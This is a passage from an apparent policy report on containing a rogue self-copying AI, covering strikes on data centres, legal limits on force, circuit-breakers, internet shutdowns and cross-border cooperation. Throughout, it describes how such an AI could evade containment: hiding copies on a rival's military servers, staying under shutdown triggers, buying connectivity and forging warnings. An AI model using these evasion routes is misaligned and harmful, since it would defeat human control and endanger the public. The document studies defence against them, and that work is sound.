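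A strike is quicker, but responders learn almost nothing from it. It can target the cooling units and generators, which usually stand in the open, instead of the computers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. This would stop the copies but leave their weights on the disks, where anyone who repaired the cooling or took the disks could use them. To destroy the weights, a strike would have to destroy the halls where people work.

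Even then, strikes eradicate the AI only if the attackers know every building that holds a copy. Suppose there are copies at five known sites and each strike has a 90% chance of destroying everything at its target. The chance of destroying all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten sites it is 35%, and with one unknown backup it is zero. Strikes therefore make most sense soon after a large model has escaped, when it may occupy a single cluster.

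Moving data abroad can protect it in a war. In 2022 Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile attack had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre. The government kept working because it had quickly moved its systems to cloud servers elsewhere in Europe.

On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon's cloud data centres. Amazon said that drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). Cloud companies divide each region into zones so that customers who use several can keep running if one fails. The attack knocked out two of the Emirati region's three zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

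Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn found no confirmation that the attacks affected American military computing, so the only people known to have been affected were civilians. Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* describes another reported strike about a month later. Amazon had been helping customers move to its other regions after an earlier disruption in Bahrain. A rogue AI with a paid account could move in the same way, perhaps with Amazon's help.

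A military strike on a data centre is a last resort, because its staff or electricity supplier can nearly always stop the machines with less harm. An electromagnetic pulse would cause damage over a far larger area than a strike.

### When force is lawful

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other. The main exceptions are action the Security Council authorises and self-defence against an armed attack. A government can also consent to foreign troops on its territory, which is the simplest legal basis for an operation there.

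The Charter's article on self-defence does not specify that the attacker must be a state. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence in resolutions about terrorism, and many governments have since used force against armed groups abroad. The International Court of Justice has been more cautious. In 2004 it described the right as a response to an attack by one state on another, and a year later it declined to decide whether the right also covers large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

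Even if self-defence covers such groups, striking them means using force on some country's territory. In 2014 the United States told the UN that it could strike Islamic State in Syria because the Syrian government was unable or unwilling to stop the group. Mexico and Brazil are among the countries that have challenged this claim. Critics object that the UN Charter contains no such exception, and that the claim lets the attacking state decide whether another government is unable or unwilling to act. The claim would justify far too much if applied to a rogue AI, because no government can find every copy on its own territory, so nearly every country would count as "unable", including the United States.

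Remotely deleting a copy of the AI from a computer in another country would usually fall well short of a use of force, but it could still be unlawful. Britain has argued since 2018 that international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. France disagrees, and says an intrusion into its systems can violate its sovereignty. British responders who deleted a copy from a French server without France's permission might therefore offend an ally while believing they had acted legally.

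The Posse Comitatus Act generally bars American federal troops from enforcing the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Cyber Command can lend the FBI tools and expertise, but soldiers should not search people's home computers themselves. National Guard members under a governor's command are outside the ban, which makes them easier to use. British soldiers can help the civil authorities on request but normally have no police powers. These limits matter little in an emergency of this kind, because the police mainly need more technicians, and the military can supply them without taking charge.

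### Whether an AI can commit an armed attack

A rogue AI could certainly do enough harm to meet the threshold for an armed attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from lesser incidents by their scale and effects, and an AI that crashed trains and killed hundreds of people would probably qualify on that measure. It makes no difference that the weapon is software.

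A rogue AI that no person directs is not an attacker that the law recognises. Every case the court has considered involved a state or an organised group of people. A lawyer could compare the AI's copies to a wildfire, and states do not claim self-defence against fires. The comparison is imperfect because a fire does not choose targets or change tactics when firefighters arrive. A government facing mass deaths would probably call the event an armed attack. Many other governments would probably accept this if the response stayed on its own territory, but they would be much less forgiving if it bombed a country that had done nothing wrong.

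The rule of necessity may be a better fit because it does not require an enemy. It can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when nothing else will protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, as long as the breach does not seriously damage another state's essential interests. For example, in 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground in international waters off Cornwall and began spilling oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no government protested.

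Necessity could similarly excuse deleting a copy from a foreign server when the local authorities cannot be reached in time, but it is unlikely to excuse a missile strike. Most lawyers think necessity cannot justify aggression, and the Torrey Canyon was an abandoned ship at sea with no one living nearby.

### Strikes in a rival's territory

If American forces attacked copies of the AI in a Chinese data centre, China would see the attack but could not easily see the copies, particularly if the attack destroyed them. Even a true American explanation might therefore sound like a pretext. A purely digital operation would also look like espionage or preparation for war, because the first steps are the same.

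The gain would rarely justify this. Suppose a strike removed 200 of the 500 out-of-reach copies in the earlier example. At 10% growth a day, the remaining 300 would grow back to 500 in about five days. By then, the United States would have lost any hope of Chinese help with those hosts and might be at war.

Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that law enforcement takedowns are usually more transparent than military ones and less provocative abroad, and that using armed forces against non-state groups could encourage more aggression between states. If the copies are on a rival state's computers, it would be safer still to give that state the evidence and let its own engineers remove them, even if they took a week longer than Cyber Command would. An AI that follows the news might also learn which computers nobody dares to attack, and copy itself to a rival's military servers for that reason.

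### When the military's own AI is compromised

Armed forces increasingly rely on AI for the work they would do in response to a rogue AI. Rudd says Cyber Command's uses of AI include detection, exploitation, and command and control. According to Kahn, several news organisations reported that American forces used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran.

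A copy of the rogue AI could steal a password to such a system or plant false records in the data it analyses. The danger is greater if the military uses the same model that escaped, because a trick that works on one may work on the other. A compromised system might overlook computers that are running the rogue AI. Worse, it might recommend an innocent target, and a commander in a hurry might accept it.

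Military units should therefore test their AI before relying on it, for example by hiding known copies of the rogue AI in a sealed network and checking whether their AI reports them. They can also have a model from a different developer repeat the analysis. People would be too slow to check 100,000 alarms by hand, but they can check a handful of proposed strikes, and they should confirm each target from original records that no AI has summarised.

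The rogue AI could also have come from the armed forces. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that existing AI tools can already handle nearly every stage of a cyberattack, and that the main remaining task is to combine them into one reliable agent. They found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. But they expect states to design such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, and to rush them into service without proper testing.

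Dubber and Lazar also warn that a state might build a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates by itself if an enemy kills the country's leaders or cuts it off from the internet. Disconnecting a host is normally the safest way to contain a copy, but with this kind of agent, disconnection could set off the attack. Responders would need to know that before disconnecting any machine, and only the unit that built the agent in secret could tell them. Any government that develops one should give its lead agency sealed instructions for recognising it and switching it off.

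## Shutting down shared infrastructure and using AI against AI

Copies may keep spreading even after police, companies and armed forces have removed all those they can find. A government could then interfere with systems that the copies share with everyone else, such as the internet and the power grid, or release software to fight the AI. Neither measure would require knowing where each copy is, but both would harm far more bystanders than cleaning computers one at a time.

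### Automatic stops and authorised escalation

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much they disrupt critical infrastructure:

- **Class 0** affects at most one facility. Responders monitor more closely, isolate particular systems or use AI against the AI.
- **Class 1** restricts infrastructure more widely. Responders close whole cloud regions, divide or cut networks, and disable robots.
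- **Class 2** is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power and factories. It could interrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for preventing something even worse.

Cleaning 10,000 home computers fits none of these well, since it goes far beyond one facility but restricts no critical infrastructure. A government that followed the scheme literally might start shutting down networks as soon as copies of the AI left a single building, even though a large clean-up would do much less damage.

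The classes also need a trigger. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset. Against an adversary, he wants deliberate escalation, with higher officials approving each harsher step and keeping it in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

Stock markets, power grids and nuclear reactors already have circuit-breakers. American exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and stop for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020. On power grids, relays disconnect some customers when the frequency drops too low, which keeps the rest of the grid running. Reactors shut down within seconds when a safety limit is crossed. At Fukushima in 2011 this worked after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled the cooling and three cores melted. Stopping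 a copy of the AI can also leave a danger behind, because its weights stay on the disk.

A badly designed circuit-breaker can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced one that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before the limit was reached, the markets closed early twice in four days, and regulators dropped the rule. An AI that knew the limits could stay just below them or trigger a shutdown on purpose. This is a good reason to use circuit-breakers mainly for accidents, as Gruetzemacher suggests.

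Circuit-breakers would be most useful inside AI companies and data centres. For example, a data centre could automatically pause any outgoing transfer the size of a large model's weights until a person approves it. Gruetzemacher also wants systems to disconnect by default if someone tampers with the circuit-breaker. This makes sense for a cluster of AI chips, but in a hospital it would let an attacker cause an outage by tampering.

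### A nuclear pulse

The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States could in theory take quickly, alone and with worldwide effect: a nuclear explosion in space, a global internet shutdown and the use of special-purpose AI against the rogue one. Vermeer told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026).

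A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. In July 1962, an American test about 250 miles above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away.

An explosion would cause severe damage in only part of the area it affects. Vermeer estimates that the field from one explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but would exceed 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000. At that strength, it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The atmosphere would also have to recover between explosions.

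Many copies of the AI would probably survive an electromagnetic pulse. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse's field about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar shielding. Home computers have less protection, so a pulse might destroy ordinary people's devices while leaving the largest models running.

Damage to the power grid might be more reliable, but if the AI has its own generators or intact backups, people need the grid more than it does. The pulse would also look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If responders know which data centres to target, they can cut the power to them instead.

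### Shutting down the global internet

The internet has no main switch. Vermeer considers three ways to attack it, through routing, domain names and physical connections.

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and there is no official list of them. Other networks would also detect such a large change and might automatically filter or reverse it. Responders could instead revoke the digital certificates used in a more secure version of BGP, but few networks have adopted that version.

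The domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of these have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government would have to persuade only allies to help shut the servers down. However, the root servers run on nearly 2,000 machines worldwide, and many other computers store recent answers, so Vermeer expects most lookups to keep working for about a day. Copies of the AI could also do without names much more easily than people could, by storing numerical addresses, as machines infected with Sality did by keeping lists of one another.

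Physical disconnection is more thorough but slower. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks shutting down the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links, satellites and connections within each country would remain. Disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and he considers it impossible to do in time to be useful.

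Even a perfect shutdown would only contain the AI. If it stopped all spreading for 12 days while owners kept removing copies at the earlier rate of 0.07 a day, the population would fall to 43% of its starting size. At 3% growth a day, it would recover about four weeks after the internet came back. A shutdown is therefore worthwhile only if responders can remove copies much faster while it lasts, and they would have to do so without the internet.

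Slowing large transfers might achieve much of the same effect with less disruption. At one megabit a second, the 119-gigabyte model from Air and colleagues' experiment would take 11 days to send, while email and card payments would still work. But a compressed model of 15 gigabytes would take only about a day and a half, and a copy of the AI could send parts of a file over several connections. Internet providers could impose such a limit more easily on homes than on data centres, whose customers routinely send huge files.

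### Iran's shutdowns in 2026

A government can switch off much of a country's internet, as Iran did twice in 2026. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates the first shutdown to 8–25 January, during protests, and the second to 1 March–26 May, during the war with the United States and Israel. Most of Iran's foreign traffic passes through one state company, which could discard it at the border, whereas the United States has no comparable gateway.

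*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that the shutdown took more than two hours to bring traffic almost to a halt. In that time, a copy of a rogue AI in a data centre could have sent its weights abroad several times.

A worldwide scan detected about 935,000 machines in Iran before the shutdowns. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the number fell to about 19,000 in January and to 10,000 or 11,000 in late March, roughly 1% of normal. Some of the machines still visible only appeared to be in Iran, and their traffic never passed through the gateway. Others belonged to mobile networks, hosting companies and the state's own network. A copy of a rogue AI on one of those might have kept its connection to the outside world.

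People found other ways to get online. Aceto and colleagues cite an estimate that activists had smuggled about 50,000 Starlink satellite terminals into the country since 2022. The government jammed the signals, and in some areas up to 80% of the data was lost, but other areas had few problems. Euronews (2026) reported that during the second shutdown approved users could buy an exemption called Internet Pro, while others paid more than 12 times as much per gigabyte for private connections that evaded the block. A rogue AI with money could probably have bought access too.

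Iran also has a domestic network that can work without the global internet. During a shutdown, this network protects banks and hospitals from some of the damage, but copies of a rogue AI inside the country could keep spreading over it. In the first days of the January shutdown, the authorities cut much of the domestic network too, which would have contained copies better but done more harm.

Checking that a shutdown works is difficult. More than 80% of Iran's address blocks stayed in the global routing (BGP) tables throughout its shutdowns, so anyone watching only those tables would have missed them. After each shutdown ended, scans counted about 3.6 times as many machines as before. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the excess to gateway equipment that answered for machines that did not exist. Responders would need to send test traffic from many places, and preferably also measure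 from inside the country.

Estimates of the financial cost of Iran's internet shutdown are rough. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, put direct losses at $37.35 million a day, or about $3.3 billion over the 88 days it counted, according to Independent Persian. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) multiplies Iran's daily GDP by the digital economy's 4% share and gives a similar figure of $40.64 million a day. An official at Iran's Chamber of Commerce said indirect losses were probably twice the direct ones, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026).

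The same method gives direct losses of about $8 billion a day for the United States, assuming a yearly GDP of $30 trillion and a digital share of 10%. Adding indirect losses in the same ratio as in Iran brings the total to about $25 billion a day, or $100 billion over four days. The total leaves out deaths, such as those that occur when an ambulance service cannot find a patient. It may also understate the economic damage, because more American businesses depend on cloud services, both abroad and at home.

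Shutdowns are common elsewhere too. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) counts at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* finds no evidence that they achieve their goals, but those goals include calming unrest and preventing cheating in exams, so the finding is of little help in judging whether a shutdown would slow self-copying software. These uses do show how readily governments would use the power for other purposes.

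### Who can order a shutdown

American law makes it easier to shut down radio transmitters than wired networks. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations and other transmitters in a national emergency, a power that might cover mobile masts and satellite terminals. The president can close wired networks only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, which would be hard to justify against a rogue AI with no state behind it. Lawyers disagree about how far the law applies to the internet, and no president has used it to shut the internet down.

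Britain's Communications Act 2003 lets a minister have the regulator, Ofcom, suspend or restrict a company's network to protect public safety or national security, even in peacetime. India often orders shutdowns. Its rules limit each order to 15 days and require a committee to review it. In 2020 India's Supreme Court ruled that the government must publish its orders and cannot suspend the internet indefinitely.

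A law for this kind of emergency should combine Britain's broad trigger with limits like India's, but India's 15 days is too long for a country that might lose $25 billion a day. An order that expires after 24 hours unless a court or legislature renews it would be safer. The law should also let ministers limit large transfers or cut off one region, because a minister whose only option is a full shutdown may wait too long to order it.

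### Software that spreads to fight the AI

Vermeer is somewhat more hopeful about using special-purpose AI against a rogue AI, though he calls the approach highly speculative. One idea is "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto the rogue AI's hosts and use up the computing power it needs. A language model cannot load unless enough memory is free on its GPU, so even a simple program could keep it out by occupying that memory. But if a copy of the rogue AI were already running with full control of the host, it could delete the program.

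Some malware has already kept a rival out in this way. In 2016 a worm called Hajime began infecting cameras and home routers, then closed the entry points used by Mirai, a botnet that was attacking websites. Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 devices infected with Hajime the following spring. But Hajime's unknown author now controlled those devices, and restarting a device removed both the worm and its protection.

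The Welchia worm shows how much harm a well-meant clean-up can do. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. Welchia appeared a week later. It broke in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's fix and restarted the computer. It was programmed to delete itself in 2004.

Welchia scanned for new machines so heavily that it clogged the networks it was supposed to help. It disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network, and in September the State Department's system for checking visa applicants failed. Welchia also infected cash machines at two banks. Its author had no way to slow it down once it was spreading, and nobody had tested it on those machines.

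A self-spreading tool against a rogue AI would have to search for hosts at least as hard, and it would face an opponent that adapts. Vermeer suggests building in a kill switch but calls it optional, partly because the AI might find the switch and use it. He also thinks stopping the AI might matter more than recovery. That could be true if human survival were at stake, but in any smaller emergency nobody should release such a tool without a reliable way to stop it.

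### Hunter-killer AI

Vermeer's other proposal is an AI that finds and removes copies of the rogue AI. This defensive AI would have to break into hosts, defeat an adaptive opponent and remain under human control. He doubts that it could do all three, because the restrictions that keep it under control might also make it lose. Its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, which would be an important advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal or rent each chip.

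Gruetzemacher prefers to use such an AI after containment, because the AI does not quickly cut off the power, networks or chips that a rogue AI depends on. He lists "countermeasure AI" under Class 0 in one place and puts Vermeer's tools in Class 1 in another. Both classifications can be right, because an AI that searches a company's own servers with permission is a normal security product, while one that breaks into strangers' computers becomes a second rogue AI if anything goes wrong.

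The permitted version of a defensive AI could do most of the useful work. Its weights would stay in a few guarded data centres, and it would act on other computers only through security software their owners had already installed. It would never copy itself, and its passwords would expire every few hours unless a person renewed them. If it malfunctioned, its operators could turn it off from one place.

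Even under central control, a removal tool sent everywhere on the same day could fail everywhere at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to postpone operations. Testing the tool beforehand on a broad sample of real systems, including hospital equipment, would reduce the risk.

### Repairing flaws before copies use them

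AI can also make computers harder to break into. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced fixes for 11.

Models were soon finding flaws in software that experts had examined for years. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated 14 of them as serious. In April Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in important software, but that software makers had fixed less than 1% of them.

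Repair is therefore the slower part. Someone has to check that each fix works and does not break anything else, and then millions of owners have to install it. Attackers can use AI to study a published fix and work out how to attack machines that don't have it yet. Governments could help most by paying people to maintain widely used free software and by arranging automatic updates for neglected devices.

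Fixing flaws slows the spread of copies but does not remove the copies that already exist. It also does little against a copy that has stolen a valid password or pays for its server. But a repair stays in place after the emergency, unlike an internet shutdown, which helps only while it lasts.

### When a drastic measure is worth its cost

A simple rule can help decide whether to use any of these measures. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, H the harm it would do if nobody acted, e the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. Acting is worthwhile on average if

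p · e · H > C.

Suppose a shutdown would cost $100 billion and prevent 20% of a $10 trillion harm. If the threat is real, the benefit is $2 trillion, so acting is worthwhile if p, the probability that the threat is real, is above 5%. The numbers are invented, but $100 billion is about the cost of the four-day American shutdown estimated above.

The least certain number is e, because nobody has tried any of these measures against a rogue AI. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold moves as follows:

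| Share of harm prevented (e) | Probability needed (p) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% |

If e is below 1%, the shutdown is not justified even if the threat is certain. If advisers disagree about e, they should average their estimates before calculating the threshold for p. For example, a 90% chance that a shutdown prevents 2% of the harm and a 10% chance that it prevents 40% gives an average of 5.8%, so p would have to be above 17%.

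Uncertainty about e, the share of harm a shutdown would prevent, matters even more if the most dangerous AI is also the hardest to stop. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the first, a capable AI would do $18 trillion of harm, and a shutdown would prevent 5% of it. In the second, a weaker AI would do $2 trillion of harm, and a shutdown would prevent 35% of it. The average harm is still $10 trillion and the average e is still 20%, but the expected benefit of a shutdown falls from $2 trillion to $800 billion and the threshold rises to 12.5%.

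The rule should also compare a drastic measure with the best cheaper alternative. If cutting off stolen accounts and rented servers would prevent 15% of the harm, a shutdown that raised this to 20% would add only five percentage points. The government would then need to be 20% sure before paying another $100 billion.

Gruetzemacher suggests the simpler test of using a class of measures once the harm is about as large as the damage the measures would do. This test agrees with the rule only if the threat is certain and the measures work perfectly. If the probability of the threat (p) is 5% and the effectiveness of the measures (e) is 20%, the harm has to be 100 times the damage from the measures.

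A 5% threshold would be hard to defend in public, because a government that acted on well-judged 5% chances would be wrong 19 times out of 20. Stopping the one real threat might justify the cost of the 19 false alarms, but voters would probably not accept a third shutdown after two false alarms. The rule can also justify almost any measure if H is large enough. If the harm were $1,000 trillion, a 0.05% chance that the threat was real would justify the shutdown, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. Gruetzemacher demands very high confidence before any Class 2 measure, though he admits that responders may not reach it in time. A reasonable compromise is to require independent confirmation that copies are spreading before applying the rule.

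Responders can also learn more about e before ordering a wider shutdown. They could limit large transfers in one region for a few hours and see whether the number of new copies falls there compared with similar regions. The AI might notice the trial and prepare for a wider shutdown, so responders should have the shutdown orders ready before the trial begins.

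## Getting states to act together

Even if a country cleans its own computers and slows its own networks, new copies can arrive from abroad. In Air and colleagues' experiment, a model spread over machines in four countries in under three hours. Getting a foreign server searched takes far longer. A prosecutor normally has to request mutual legal assistance, in which one country's courts and police gather evidence for another. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report* (2014), based on replies from about 40 countries, puts the usual response time at six to 24 months. At the growth rate of 3% a day used earlier, a population of copies would grow about 200-fold in six months, unless it ran out of hosts first.

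Much of the delay comes from paperwork. Someone has to translate the request, a ministry often has to approve it at each end, and a local prosecutor may then need a court order. Investigators often give up, many requests arrive incomplete, and others fail because the act is not a crime in both countries. The last of these would be a serious problem with AI copies that no person released.

Police officers therefore contact one another directly, 10 to 50 times as often as they use the formal route. Courts often cannot accept what officers learn this way as evidence. That matters less for a rogue AI, because responders mainly want the server isolated and may have nobody to put on trial. Many countries also run contact points that answer urgent requests around the clock, but the Cybercrime Convention Committee found that these played too small a part in legal assistance. It also found too few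 statistics to show how much time they save. Coverage seems uneven too. In a survey in the Cyber Policy Portal database, 60% of countries in Africa, the Americas and Europe reported having channels for urgent requests, compared with 20% in Asia and Oceania.

The quickest legal route is probably for a country that finds foreign addresses in its own investigation to send them to the governments concerned without requesting anything in return. Each government can then open a case under its own law. German officials told the committee that they used this route daily, while France, Japan and the Netherlands used it rarely or never. Responders should send every affected country its list of suspected hosts within hours, and reserve formal requests for evidence that a court will need later.

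### What the treaties allow

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, in force since 2004, has 84 member countries, not including China or Russia. One member can ask another to preserve data quickly, to search a computer and to seize the data on it. Members must also give their own authorities the power to delete data or make it inaccessible, which would cover the weights of a copy of the AI. A request only to preserve data would not stop the copy from running.

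A later addition to the convention, published by the UK government as *Second Additional Protocol Cybercrime* (2022), lets authorities send requests directly to service providers and get faster help in emergencies. It defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. Copies of an AI that were only renting servers quietly would not meet that definition, although they are easiest to remove at that stage.

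Since August 2026, EU rules have let a judge or prosecutor in one participating country order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. This shows that governments can agree on deadlines short enough to be useful, but the orders cover only data and can't require a provider to switch anything off.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually reach more of the countries that matter. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea signed it, according to Global Initiative, but the United States did not. Members could ask one another to preserve data quickly and would have their own round-the-clock network. Ratification has been very slow in the first year or so, though it could speed up. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) reports that 95 states had signed by early November 2026 but only three had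 ratified. The convention needs 40 parties to take effect, according to UNODC, the UN's crime office.

Governments are already arguing about what to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe Chinese and Russian proposals for a protocol that would cover AI. They report that states failed in January 2026 to agree on how far outside groups may take part in the convention's meetings. A protocol is due to come up at a UN meeting in January 2027, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, fears that the talks will give Russia another chance to promote state control of information. A short, separate agreement on self-copying AI would avoid that dispute.

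### The US–China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, and the Chinese government calls it a channel for "AI incidents" (both texts appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Neither government's sentence about the channel defines an incident or names an office that would receive warnings. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it.

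In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries were still establishing the channel and also expected to compare how they test models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Washington had issued its rule on remote access to AI chips three days before the meeting, and Beijing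 objected to the rule.

Bessent said the United States and China would each notify the other of serious incidents involving their own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which drew on the official text of his speech (*США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026)). American officials might then have no duty to tell Beijing if they found copies of a modified Chinese model, or of a model they could not identify. The duty should instead depend on where the copies are and whether they are spreading. Trump and Xi could settle this at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

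### What makes a hotline work

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy in full. The line carried text, so nobody had to interpret a tense conversation as it happened, and operators tested it every hour. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft had suddenly taken off to help a US ship that Israel had attacked. Responders might similarly need to explain to other states a sudden cyber operation against copies of a rogue AI.

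Lines between Washington and Beijing have a poorer record. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, US officials struggled for hours to reach anyone senior by phone. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call about the balloon that the United States had just shot down. Calls on a line that depends on politicians tend to go unanswered when relations are worst. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1988, are a better model because their staff work around the clock and are used to exchanging routine notices. Engineers should staff the AI channel and use it every week for tests and near-misses, so that a real warning is not the first message they receive.

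A first message about escaped copies would have to give the other government something it could check for itself:

- the digital fingerprints of the weights, and a sample of the software that runs them
- the addresses of suspected hosts in the receiving country, with the time of each sighting
- a prediction, such as which address a host will contact in the next few hours
- what the sender has found on its own territory, and whether the model came from one of its own companies
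- what it wants done and by when, and what it promises not to do in the meantime
- how sure it is, and the name of an engineer who can answer questions

The prediction may be the most persuasive item, because Chinese engineers could check it without trusting anything else in the message. Admitting that the model is American would also help, since governments rarely invent embarrassing facts about themselves. The sender should leave out the model's weights, because sending them would hand over the AI itself. The two sides also need authentication codes exchanged in person, because a capable AI might forge a warning or a reassuring reply.

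### Agreeing on the plan beforehand

Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have rehearsed some of these decisions in exercises that RAND Europe, UK AISI and the Canadian institute Mila developed together. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each session. In the first turn, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The second turn introduced an equally capable rival model with few safeguards, whose weights anyone could download. Ministers could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that did not affect the downloadable model.

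Players spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they wanted thresholds for this agreed beforehand. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Acting against the company also meant admitting that the government had supported the wrong product. Players disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. They found international negotiation too slow to help during the crisis.

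Criminals caused the trouble in this scenario, so the sessions show little about how officials would treat an AI that nobody controls. The second turn still closely resembles a case involving copies of an openly published model. The quarrel over national champions would probably recur too, because a government might hesitate to tell its rivals that a company it had funded had lost control of its product. RAND's American players did face a rogue AI, and their main obstacle was not knowing who was responsible.

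The British think tank Chatham House proposes that states write crisis agreements in advance. They would settle the scope, wording and basic mechanisms in separate modules, which they could combine to suit the emergency. Crossing an agreed "red line" would activate the relevant protocol. The UN's technology office and other international bodies could prepare their own procedures without waiting for a treaty. Allied countries' AI safety institutes would supply joint teams of experts, much as the World Health Organization sends doctors to an outbreak.

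The think tank's example is a 2016 deal to phase down certain greenhouse gases, which governments could conclude fairly quickly because the United States had drafted it years earlier. Chernobyl is a closer parallel because it was an emergency. The Soviet Union said nothing in public until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days after the accident. A convention requiring countries to report such accidents came too late for Chernobyl itself, but governments adopted it within five months, helped by guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before.

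Chatham House would postpone the disputes about enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty to make drafting easier, but with copies spreading across borders, those disputes would come up on the first day. It would be better for governments to agree now on one narrow promise, that each country's own agency will isolate a computer running a copy within, say, 12 hours of receiving evidence in a set format, and report back. No foreign official would touch the machine, so governments would give up very little sovereignty.

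### When a government will not help

Some governments would refuse anyway, and the right response depends on the reason.

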